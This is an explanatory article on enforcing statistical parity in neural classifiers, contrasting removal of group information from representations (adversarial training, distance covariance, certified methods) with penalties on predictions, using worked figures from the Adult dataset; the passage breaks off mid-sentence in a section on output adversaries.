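# Penalising a classifier's predictions for statistical parity while removing group information from its representation

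## Statistical parity and the two places where a network can enforce it

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is a fairness criterion for automated decisions. A classifier satisfies it when its prediction is independent of a sensitive attribute (S), such as sex, race or region, so that every group gets positive decisions at the same rate. Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers trained on historical records, and concern that those records reflect past discrimination has made parity one of the most studied fairness criteria in machine learning.

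Someone who wants to push a classifier towards parity can alter the training data, alter the training, or post-process by changing scores or thresholds afterwards without retraining. Most research alters the training. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review that put 212 of 341 studies in this category. In a neural network, training can remove information about S from the internal representation, penalise the network's predictions when they differ by group, or do both.

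*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the Adult data, a standard benchmark, as 45,222 individuals from the 1994 US Census. The task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours, and S here is sex. A network does this in two steps. An encoder turns a person's attributes X into a list of internal numbers, the representation Z. A head then turns Z into a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold (usually 0.5) turns the score into a decision. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) makes the same split but calls the head a decoder. The head is often tiny. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), it is a linear classifier on top of the last hidden layer, so the encoder contains almost everything the network has learned.

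Leaving sex out of X does not solve the problem. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) lists among the Adult columns "relationship", a column whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". An encoder can infer many people's sex from that column alone and predict the rest fairly well from occupation and hours. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) calls this proxy discrimination and gives the example of redlining, where a person's address stood in for their ethnicity.

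### Computing a parity gap

For the Adult task, parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men),

where Ŷ is the decision. The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides, which papers write as ΔSP or ΔDP. Zhang and colleagues published test results by sex for a plain logistic regression on Adult. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, but a parity gap depends only on the decisions, so the arithmetic would be the same for a deep network.

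| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 5,421 | 10,860 |
| Actually earn over $50,000 | 590 | 3,256 |
| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 445 | 2,759 |
| Correct positive predictions | 325 | 2,062 |
| Wrong positive predictions | 120 | 697 |

The model gives a positive decision to 445 of 5,421 women, or 8.2%, and to 2,759 of 10,860 men, or 25.4%. The parity gap, which is calculated without the row of actual earnings, is 17.2 percentage points.

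That row gives the base rate (π), the share of a group whose true label is positive: 10.9% for women and 30.0% for men. The labels differ between the sexes by 19.1 percentage points, slightly more than the decisions do. The classifier classifies 86% of people correctly, so its parity gap mostly reflects a difference it learned from the data rather than a malfunction.

With this many people, the sampling error in the gap is only about half a point. For a subgroup of 50 people, the error would be several points, so a penalty on the gap may fit the model to noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) takes its title from this problem, which gets worse as people divide groups more finely, for example by sex and race together.

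### Three strengths of parity

The 17.2-point gap is specific to one threshold, and a different threshold would give a different gap. "Parity" can mean equal rates of positive decisions at one threshold, equal average scores, or identical distributions of scores, and a model can satisfy one of these while badly failing another.

In an example from Han and colleagues, one group has four people who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, while the other has six people who all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so parity of average scores holds. But with a decision threshold of 0.45, 20% of the first group and 100% of the second get a positive decision.

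Their other example fails the opposite way. One group's scores are 0.35 and 0.55, and the other's are 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, each group gets one positive decision out of two, so the parity gap is zero. At 0.6, the first group gets none and the second still gets one, so the gap is 50 percentage points (the paper prints 0.67, which looks like a mistake). The groups' average scores also differ by 0.1.

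Only the requirement on whole distributions avoids both problems. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call it strong demographic parity. It requires the score itself to be independent of S, so the two groups have equal decision rates at every threshold and equal average scores. They also show that violations can be measured by averaging the parity gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' scores, which is roughly the least average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. In the example with equal averages of 0.5, that distance is 0.16. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) starts from the same strong definition but relaxes it, on the ground that exact independence is nearly always unattainable when usefulness matters at all.

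These distinctions show up on real data. Han and colleagues trained a network on the Adult dataset with a penalty on the difference in average scores between men and women. That difference fell from 25.9 points to 1.3, but the gap in decisions at the threshold fell only from 21.8 points to 15.6.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* explains how the gap between two groups' average scores can differ so much from the gap in their decisions. If one group's scores are just below the threshold and the other's are just above it, the averages are nearly equal but the decisions are almost completely different. If both groups are well above the threshold, say at 0.6 and 0.95, the averages differ a lot but the decisions are the same. Multiplying the average-score gap by a constant doesn't fix this, so it helps to check which kind of parity a paper reports. A college that admits a different number of students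 each year, and so moves its threshold, needs the strong version, which holds at every threshold.

### Equalised odds and the argument over parity

Equalised odds instead requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. It compares people only with others who have the same true label, so groups with different base rates can receive positive decisions at different rates.

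An identity in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) connects the two criteria. In each group,

rate of positive decisions = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where TPR is the share of truly positive people who get a positive decision and FPR is the share of truly negative people who do. For women in the table above this is 0.109 × 0.551 + 0.891 × 0.025, which gives the 8.2% again. A change in one term can cancel a change in another, so a small parity gap reveals little about the error rates. The reverse also holds. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their Adult model for equalised odds, the true-positive rates came out at 55% for women and 57% for men, and the false-positive rates at 6.5% and 7.0%. The parity gap was still 10.0 points.

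People who choose parity over equalised odds mostly do so because they distrust the labels. Suppose a firm's managers promoted men more readily than equally good women. A classifier that reproduces those promotions with equal error rates also reproduces the managers' preference. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) starts from the same concern, that systems trained on historical data inherit past biases. The labels in the Adult dataset are incomes rather than anyone's judgement, so they may be accurate, but if employers underpaid women in 1994, accurate labels still reflect that underpayment.

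A more practical reason to use parity is that it needs no true labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. In their invented example, a bank predicts which applicants will repay a mortgage within the due time, perhaps ten years. The bank can check parity on new applicants the day it decides, but would have to wait years to check equalised odds.

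Statistical parity faces serious objections. Zemel and colleagues themselves note that an employer could satisfy parity among interviewees by deliberately inviting unqualified members of a protected group and expecting them to fail. Benítez-Peña and colleagues stress that parity can conflict with treating similar people alike. If two groups have different score distributions, equal acceptance rates may require a separate threshold for each group, so two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions.

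On the Adult test set, the logistic regression made 3,204 positive predictions. To make the same number at equal rates for men and women, it would have to predict a high income for about 1,067 women, but only 590 women in the set have one. At least 477 of those predictions would therefore be wrong about income, though someone who is allocating an opportunity and thinks the incomes reflect underpayment may not regard all of them as mistakes. The data cannot settle this disagreement, but Bargh and colleagues reasonably ask that anyone who relies on parity examine the base rates first.

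### Place and method are separate choices

Discussions of fair training often conflate where the constraint acts with how training computes it. The constraint can act on the representation Z or on the output. Training can compute it with a closed-form penalty, a formula added to the loss that measures the difference between groups on a batch. It can also use an adversary, a second model that learns to predict S while the main model learns to prevent it from doing so. Either method works in either place, which makes four combinations.

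An adversary that reads Z is probably what most people picture when they hear of debiasing a representation. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025), on prioritising flood aid in Bangladesh, is a recent example. Its encoder feeds one head that predicts flood damage and an adversary that predicts protected attributes from the same internal numbers. Cleaning a representation does not require an adversary, though. Zemel and colleagues did it with a formula. Their model describes each person by a set of probabilities, one for each of K "prototypes", and those probabilities are Z. The penalty is

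Σₖ |Mₖ⁺ − Mₖ⁻|,

where Mₖ⁺ and Mₖ⁻ are the average probabilities of prototype k inside and outside the protected group. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally on average.

Closed-form penalties are common at the output. Han and colleagues use the difference in average scores, and Jiang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Lee and colleagues use distance covariance, which detects both linear and non-linear dependence between predictions and S. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces the hard threshold with a steep but smooth curve centred at the same point, so that the penalty tracks decisions and gradient descent can still reduce it.

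An adversary at the output is the combination that causes the most confusion. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary for parity receives only the predictor's output. According to *Fairness Through Matching* (2025), the widely used libraries AIF360 and Fairlearn both implement this version. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) likewise defines adversarial debiasing as using an adversary that takes the predictor's output as input. A practitioner who uses "adversarial debiasing" may therefore constrain the predictions without directly constraining Z.

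Surveys can obscure whether a method acts on the output or the representation. Wan and colleagues divide the field into "explicit" methods, which put a fairness term in the objective, and "implicit" methods, which debias representations, but they class the adversary that reads the output as "implicit". The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. Han and colleagues compare "regularization" with "adversarial debiasing", but both methods act on the output, so the results bear on how to compute a constraint, not on whether to remove group information from the representation.

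Here, representation-level debiasing means any training method that makes the representation Z carry less information about the group S. An output penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when the distribution of predictions differs by group.

The output and the representation also need different measurements. The parity gap measures disparity in the output. For the representation, researchers usually use a probe, a new model trained to predict S from the frozen Z. Leakage is how far the probe's accuracy exceeds chance. Two thirds of the people in the Adult test set above are men, so a probe that always guesses "male" is right 67% of the time, and only accuracy above that would count as leakage.

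The probe has to be fresh because a weak adversary may fail during training even when Z still contains group information. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual attributes fell during adversarial training, yet a separate logistic regression could still recover considerable information about those attributes from the finished representation.

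### The datasets and the three views

Besides Adult, four datasets supply much of the evidence:

- COMPAS covers criminal offenders in Broward County, Florida, in 2013–2014, with their criminal history, a commercial tool's risk score and whether they reoffended within two years. S is usually race, and a "positive" prediction is the unwelcome one.
- CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". S is usually sex.
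- Pokec holds profiles and friendship links from a Slovak social network. Researchers typically predict a user's field of work, with region as S.
- CheXpert has about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with labels for 14 findings. S may be sex, age or race.

One view is that training should remove group information from the representation Z, so that any head later attached to Z starts without it. Zemel and colleagues imagine an impartial party who builds the representation and a vendor who may use only that representation. Supporters of the output penalty reply that parity is a property of predictions, so training should act on predictions. Lee and colleagues favour explicit penalties because they are transparent and let a decision-maker set the trade-off with accuracy. The third view favours a joint objective, a training loss with a task term, an adversarial term on Z and an output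 penalty, in the hope that each constraint corrects what the other leaves. Much of this disagreement is open to proof or experiment: whether meeting one constraint already meets the other, whether the two conflict, how much each reduces accuracy, and whether the combination beats a single method tuned with the same care.

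## The case for removing group information from the representation

A representation Z is invariant if it has the same distribution in every group. Anything a head computes from an invariant Z alone also has the same distribution in every group, whether the head is linear or deep and whatever threshold it uses. Invariance therefore gives the strong version of parity for every head, including heads that nobody has trained yet.

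People who hold this view care about future heads because the organisation that builds an encoder often isn't the one that makes the decisions. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) imagine a data owner who sells representations to vendors. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions, fair or not, and an adversarial vendor tries to discriminate by S. A penalty on the owner's predictions protects against neither, because the vendor discards the owner's head and trains a new one. With an invariant Z, the owner doesn't have to trust or monitor vendors.

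Removing group information from the representation Z hides it from the vendor only if the vendor works from Z alone. A lender who can match each Z to an applicant's address can recover group information from the address, even if Z contains none.

### From prototypes to adversaries

The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues was an early attempt to remove group information from a representation. On the Adult test data, the average probability of any prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. To test the vendor scenario, they trained a representation to predict income, then fitted a new linear predictor of age on top of it. The gap between predictions for men and women was more than 97% smaller than with a predictor of age fitted to the raw attributes, while accuracy was less than 7% lower.

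Giving both groups the same average probability for each prototype is a weaker guarantee than invariance. It ensures that a linear head gives both groups the same average score, but a non-linear head or a threshold can still pick up differences in how the probabilities spread around those averages.

An adversary can be trained to detect any kind of difference between groups. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) used one to learn features that don't reveal which dataset an example came from. Later that year, *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* applied the idea to statistical parity. Madras and colleagues kept that paper's overall design in their method, LAFTR, but changed the adversary's loss and tested the representations on tasks a third party might choose later.

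### The adversarial game

LAFTR trains an encoder together with a head and an adversary, both of which read Z. It can also include a decoder that tries to rebuild X from Z and S. The objective is

min over encoder, head and decoder, max over adversary: α·L_task + β·L_rec + γ·L_adv.

L_task is the head's error on the label, L_rec is the decoder's error, and L_adv measures how well the adversary predicts S. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between usefulness, reconstruction and fairness. The decoder matters when Z is meant for other tasks, because without it the encoder can reduce L_adv by discarding all information that isn't needed to predict the current label.

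Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, and move the encoder, head and decoder a small step that lowers the whole objective.
2. Hold those three fixed, and move the adversary a small step that raises L_adv.
3. Repeat on a new batch.

Gradient reversal updates the adversary and the encoder in one pass. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* places a layer between them that leaves Z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. The adversary gets better at predicting S using the ordinary gradient, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make S harder to predict. Standard gradient descent can then train the whole network.

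### Why the adversarial term is lowest at invariance

Suppose the two groups count equally, and let p₀(z) and p₁(z) be the densities of Z in each. The adversary outputs h(z), its estimate of the probability that S = 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it maximises

V = E₁[log h(Z)] + E₀[log(1 − h(Z))],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the two groups. At each z, this means choosing the h that maximises p₁(z) log h + p₀(z) log(1 − h). Setting the derivative to zero gives

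h*(z) = p₁(z) / (p₀(z) + p₁(z)).

The optimal adversary therefore outputs group 1's share of the density at each z. Substituting h* back into V gives

V* = −log 4 + 2·JS(p₀, p₁).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, it compares both distributions with a shared intermediate one, here their midpoint m = (p₀ + p₁)/2:

JS(p₀, p₁) = ½·KL(p₀‖m) + ½·KL(p₁‖m),

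where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m) under p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So an encoder that faces the optimal adversary can push V* down to −log 4 but no lower, and it reaches that value only when p₀ = p₁. At that point the adversary outputs 0.5 for everyone. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proved this for a network that learns to imitate real data, and the proof carries over with two groups in place of real and generated examples.

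This is the minimum of the adversarial term alone. The encoder also has to keep the task loss low, so when the label is correlated with S, minimising the full objective usually leaves some group information in the representation. A larger γ moves the representation closer to invariance.

### What imperfect removal guarantees

Since exact invariance is rare, the case depends heavily on what approximate invariance can guarantee. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. "The head accepts this person" is an event that depends only on Z. So for any head,

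parity gap ≤ TV(p₀, p₁).

An adversary can in principle measure the right-hand side. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each group. If it guesses group 1 whenever Z falls in some region A, it is right for a share P₁(A) of group 1 and a share 1 − P₀(A) of group 0, so

2 × balanced accuracy − 1 = P₁(A) − P₀(A).

The best possible adversary chooses the region that makes this difference largest, and the largest difference is the total variation distance. Therefore

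parity gap of any head ≤ TV(p₀, p₁) = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1.

If the best possible adversary reaches 55% balanced accuracy, no head can have a parity gap above 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, or 10 points. The limit is zero at 50% balanced accuracy and 50 points at 75%. Each threshold defines its own head, so the limit holds at every threshold.

Madras and colleagues prove the bound by using an unfair head as an adversary. For example, an adversary can guess sex from the decisions of the previous section's logistic regression on Adult, guessing "man" if the model predicts a high income and "woman" if it doesn't. These guesses are right for 25.4% of men and 91.8% of women, a balanced accuracy of 58.6%. Doubling that and subtracting 100 gives 17.2 points, which is the model's parity gap. If no adversary could beat 55% on some representation, no head on that representation could have a parity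 gap above 10 points.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. The same guesses are right for only 47.5% of the people in the test set, while always guessing "man" is right for 67%. An adversary trained to maximise ordinary accuracy may therefore learn to always guess "man" and fail to detect the disparity. To avoid this, Madras and colleagues replace cross-entropy with an error averaged within each group. For a yes-or-no adversary, the resulting L_adv equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is the quantity in the bound. They acknowledge that this loss can be hard to optimise with gradients.

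Cross-entropy can also make leakage look smaller than it is. Suppose Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 55% of one group and 45% of the other. A head that outputs this bit has a 10-point parity gap, but the optimal adversary's average cross-entropy is 0.688, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. In this example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the total variation distance. A parity gap of several points is therefore still possible when the adversary's training curve looks flat at chance.

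### Heads that someone else trains later

Madras and colleagues tested the vendor scenario on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with S as the patient's age, split at 70. They trained several encoders, froze them, and fitted heads with no fairness term to ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular condition. They measured unfairness by equalised odds, adding the gaps between the two age groups in false-positive and false-negative rates.

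LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks. Its gap averaged 0.16 over all ten, compared with 0.24 for an encoder trained with no fairness term. An encoder from a network with a fairness penalty on its output averaged 0.23, and one trained against an adversary that received only the output averaged 0.25. Constraining the original head therefore did almost nothing to reduce the gap for the heads that replaced it, which is probably the best evidence for the paper's view.

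Even so, LAFTR left some group information in Z. A fresh probe predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy, against 78.7% for the encoder with no fairness term and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. The two-point gain over constant guessing matters because the smaller group is only about 26% of patients. To gain that much overall, the probe must guess "smaller group" at rates that differ between the two groups by at least about 8 points. The probe is a possible head, so a vendor could build one with a parity gap of that size. Some of this leakage may be deliberate, because Madras and colleagues trained these encoders for equalised odds, which lets Z differ between groups whose base rates differ.

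Newer systems separate the encoder from its user even further. A tabular foundation model is a large network that learns from many tables in advance and predicts on a new table without retraining. A bank that uses one has no training run to add an output penalty to. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient reversal during the initial training, on synthetic tables in which a randomly chosen column serves as S. The bank then only has to mark which column is sensitive. On 120 tasks from US census surveys, this reduced measures of group unfairness by 32–75% and lowered accuracy by 2–11%, relative to the strongest ordinary foundation model.

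Kenfack and colleagues also probed the representations, using income prediction in Alabama. The probe's AUC (a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance) for the sensitive attribute was 0.783 on the raw attributes and 0.542 on the representation with the strongest fairness setting. A probe for the income label scored 0.834 on the raw attributes and 0.805 on the representation, but the 0.805 comes from a much weaker fairness setting. The results therefore don't show that a single representation had both the low AUC for the sensitive attribute and the high AUC for income.

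### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A data owner has to estimate the total variation distance from a sample, and an encoder can fit that sample too closely. Group information may seem to have gone on the training data and reappear on new people. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, designed a method called FRG to deal with this. The user chooses a maximum parity gap ε and an acceptable failure probability δ. FRG then works as follows:

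1. Set aside part of the training data, 10% in the experiments, for a final test.
2. Use the rest to train an encoder that looks likely to pass the test.
3. Train a separate adversary to predict S from the encoder's output.
4. Run the adversary on the set-aside data and calculate an upper confidence limit for its parity gap.
5. Release the encoder if the limit is at most ε. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

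If an encoder fails, FRG doesn't test another on the same data, because one would eventually pass by luck. The adversary can stand in for the worst possible head because of an identity. When the decision Ŷ and S are both binary,

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S).

Var(S) is fixed, so the head with the largest gap is the one whose decisions covary most strongly with S.

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six earlier methods on Adult, health records and Californian income data. They set δ to 0.1 and trained each method on 20 random training sets for each value of ε, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult. FRG stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs and produced a representation in at least 90%.

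Most of the older methods did worse. LAFTR and three others met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, even for the task on which Luo and colleagues had tuned them. Luo and colleagues then trained heads to predict S itself, as an adversarial vendor would. Five of the six older methods failed more often on these tasks, especially when ε was small. The exception, FARE, restricts Z to a finite set of values. It stayed within the limits, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than ε.

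Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. Two failures in 20, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. The contrast with the older methods is informative, but the experiment can't confirm that FRG's failure rate is below 10%.

### Removing group information without an adversary

Adversarial training can be unstable, and some researchers have replaced the adversary with a formula. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, use distance covariance, the measure that Lee and colleagues apply to predictions, but apply it to Z. With two groups, it compares distances between people in Z: if people from different groups tend to be further apart than people from the same group, the distance covariance is positive. It is zero only when Z and S are independent. The version of the loss that targets parity is

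L_task + λ·DC(S, Z) − μ·DC(Y, Z),

where DC is squared distance covariance and Y is the true label. The second term removes group information, and the third rewards the encoder for keeping information about the label.

This approach has its own guarantee for replacement heads. If the two groups make up shares p and q of the population, then

difference in average scores ≤ M/(2pq) × √DC(S, Z),

where M limits how complex the head is and, roughly, how sharply its score can change as Z changes. The total variation bound covers every head, but this one covers only heads within the limit M. A hard threshold jumps from 0 to 1, so it falls outside the bound unless a smoother function approximates it, and the approximation adds error. The bound also weakens when one group is small. The factor 1/(2pq) is 2 for equal groups and about 10.5 when one group makes up 5% of the population.

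Shi and colleagues froze each trained encoder and replaced its head with one fitted without a fairness term. The table gives the largest difference between the groups' score distributions at any threshold, in percentage points. For a binary task, this is the largest parity gap over all thresholds.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Unconstrained model | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
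| Adult: income, by sex | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Bank: deposit subscription, by age | 11.3 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| BIOS: occupation, by sex | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| MOJI: sentiment, by dialect | 39.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, by sex | 48.1 | 18.0 | 19.5 |

Most of the improvement remained after the change of head, except on BIOS, where there was little to begin with and the new head did slightly worse than the unconstrained model. Shi and colleagues ran these experiments with the equalised-odds version of their penalty, so the parity version could probably do better than the table shows. But every new head had the same task as the old one, and none was trained to discriminate. The results therefore support the claim about indifferent vendors but provide little evidence about adversarial ones.

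Dropping the adversary didn't always reduce disparity further. On Adult, a version of LAFTR, which uses an adversary, scored 6.6 on the same measure, slightly better than distance covariance. On MOJI it scored 12.8, worse than the 8.4 for distance covariance.

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure of dependence and splits Z into dimensions that the head may read and dimensions that it may not. Training pushes group information into the second set. In predicting whether a CelebA face was labelled attractive, the parity gap between men and women fell from 52.8 to 18.3 points. On Adult, the parity gap fell from 19.4 to 1.0. The researchers also trained a new linear head on a frozen representation to predict whether the person was young or old, without using sensitive labels. With one image encoder, the parity gap on this new task fell from 21.4 to 9.1 points.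 Their theoretical bound covers only linear heads.

### The best adversary and the trained one

The total variation guarantee is stated for the best possible adversary, which nobody training a network has. A trained adversary's score gives only a lower limit on the worst-case parity gap, and the data owner needs an upper limit. For example, if a trained adversary reaches 55% balanced accuracy, at least one head, the adversary itself, has a 10-point parity gap. A better adversary might reach 70%, which would mean that some head has a 40-point gap.

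The Jensen–Shannon argument has the same weakness. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) shows that when the adversary isn't optimal, training minimises only a lower bound on the divergence, so the distributions may not move closer together.

Researchers who favour this approach acknowledge the problem. Madras and colleagues warn that a data owner with a weak adversary will underestimate what a hostile vendor can do. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) says that a strong opponent might still find bias in a representation trained against a weak one, and suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. Luo and colleagues list access to an optimal adversary among FRG's assumptions, and FRG's confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for the possible existence of a better adversary. Methods without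 an adversary face a similar limit when their guarantees cover only some heads. Shkabrii and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could still recover S from the part of Z that their classifier reads.

FARE avoids the problem by restricting Z to a finite set of values. The owner can then count how often each group takes each value and calculate a limit for every head without an adversary. But the certified gaps in Luo and colleagues' experiments were loose, and a restricted Z may hold less information for vendors' tasks.

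## The case for penalising the predictions themselves

Statistical parity is a condition on decisions, so a classifier can meet it whatever its representation Z contains. Supporters of an output penalty therefore compare the two groups' predictions and add the difference to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ·D(predictions for group 0, predictions for group 1),

where D is some measure of difference and λ sets how much parity counts against accuracy.

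Penalising the predictions avoids the need for a best possible adversary. An organisation that deploys its own head needs to know only that head's parity gap, which it can estimate by counting decisions on held-out people.

The penalty also takes little compute. A closed-form D needs no second network and no min-max game, and gradient descent lowers it like any other loss. Even the more elaborate penalties only compare every pair of people in a batch, which for a batch of 1,024 means about a million comparisons of two numbers each.

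The penalty requires S only during training. Lee and colleagues give the example of insurance in the EU, where using gender to set a price is illegal. An insurer can use gender to compute the penalty during training and still leave it out of the model's inputs. An encoder trained against an adversary also needs S only during training, but setting a separate threshold for each group requires S at prediction time.

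Finally, an output penalty allows any internal computation that keeps decisions equal across groups, so the network can use S to cancel the effect of S on its other inputs. Zhang and colleagues built a small example in which a hidden quantity is 1 higher on average in group 1 than in group 0. The model receives the group r and a noisy measurement u of the hidden quantity, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement is positive. Ordinary logistic regression learned σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ is the logistic function, because both inputs are evidence about the hidden quantity. With a parity constraint on the output, the model became σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on r cancels the average difference between the groups, since u − r has the same distribution in both. Deleting r from the inputs would have left that difference in u.

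### The main penalties and what zero guarantees

Let m₀ and m₁ be the two groups' average scores, v₀ and v₁ the variances of their scores, and p the share of people in group 1. Some penalties also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/l²), which is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width l. Let K₀₀ and K₁₁ be the average similarity of pairs within each group, and K₀₁ the average similarity of pairs across groups.

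| Penalty | Value for two groups | What zero guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean gap | (m₁ − m₀)² | Equal average scores |
| Absolute covariance with S | p(1 − p) × absolute mean gap | Equal average scores |
| Correlation alignment | 4(v₁ − v₀)² | Equal variances |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), squared | K₀₀ + K₁₁ − 2K₀₁ | Identical score distributions |
| Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) | constant × p²(1 − p)² × MMD² | Identical score distributions |
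| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | log K₀₀ + log K₁₁ − 2 log K₀₁ | Identical score distributions |

The covariance row follows from the definition. If f is the score, then E[f·S] = p·m₁ and E[f] = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, so

Cov(f, S) = p·m₁ − p·(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

With two groups, covariance and the mean gap therefore measure the same thing on different scales. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for equal groups, 0.22 for men and women in the Adult test set, and 0.0475 when one group makes up 5% of the population. At the same λ, a covariance penalty, such as the one in FairGNN (a method for graph data), is about a fifth as strong with a 5% group as with equal groups. Anyone who reuses λ on a new dataset needs to allow for this difference.

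Correlation alignment is unusual among these penalties because it ignores the difference between the groups' average scores. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Making Fair Classification via Correlation Alignment*, subtract each group's average before comparing the groups. If one group's scores were 0.1 and 0.3 and the other's were 0.7 and 0.9, the penalty would be zero and the parity gap 100 percentage points. They still report smaller parity gaps on four datasets. A likely reason is that a confident network gives scores close to 0 or 1, and the variance of such scores is about m(1 − m), where m is their average. Groups with equal variances must then have averages that are roughly equal or add up to roughly 1.

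The kernel penalties can detect differences that averages miss. In the earlier example from *Retiring ΔDP* (four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9 against six of 0.5), the mean gap is zero. With l = 0.1, K₀₀ = 0.68, K₁₁ = 1 and K₀₁ = 0.29, so MMD² is 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the result depends heavily on the kernel width l. With l = 1, MMD² falls to 0.004, because MMD² for a very wide kernel is roughly 2(m₁ − m₀)²/l², which is proportional to the squared mean gap.

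HSIC compares the joint distribution of scores and S with the distribution they would have if they were independent. With two groups it is a rescaled MMD, but it also works when S is a continuous variable such as age.

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty uses the same three averages as MMD but takes their logarithms. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to fair classification. The logarithms help most when the groups are far apart. Suppose everyone in one group scores a and everyone in the other scores b. MMD² is then 2 − 2exp(−(a − b)²/l²), which is almost flat once the scores differ by several times l, so gradient descent makes little progress. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 2(a − b)²/l², whose gradient grows with the gap between the scores.

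Liu and colleagues' own theoretical argument is less convincing. They prove that for Gaussian distributions the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and call this a tighter bound. But the inequality means that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence forces a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, whereas a fairness guarantee would need a small penalty to force a small parity gap.

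### Which people the penalty moves

The squared mean gap has a simple gradient. Let aᵢ be the number that the head computes for person i before the logistic function turns it into the score fᵢ = σ(aᵢ). The derivative of σ is fᵢ(1 − fᵢ). If group 1 has n₁ people in the batch and group 0 has n₀, then

∂(m₁ − m₀)²/∂aᵢ = 2(m₁ − m₀) · fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/n₁ for a person in group 1, and

∂(m₁ − m₀)²/∂aᵢ = −2(m₁ − m₀) · fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/n₀ for a person in group 0.

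The factor fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty pushes a score of 0.5 about 25 times as hard as a score of 0.99. The push is also larger for each member of the smaller group, and it weakens for everyone as the gap closes.

The task loss pushes back. Suppose the network could set the score for each kind of person separately, and let η be the true probability of a positive label. With cross-entropy as the task loss, training settles for a woman at

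f = η + 2λ(m_men − m_women) · f(1 − f)/p_women,

and for a man at the same expression with a minus sign and p_men. Take λ = 1, a remaining gap of 10 points, and a population that is one third women. A woman who ends up with a score of 0.5 then has a true probability of 0.35, and a man with the same score has 0.575. For a woman with a score of 0.95, the true probability is 0.92, so her score has barely moved. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty has in effect set a cut-off of 35% for women and 57.5% for men. A network without sex among its inputs can only approximate this through other attributes.

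### The adversary that reads only the output

For parity, the adversary of Zhang and colleagues reads only the score. At each step it updates its own weights to lower its loss L_A. The predictor then takes a step against

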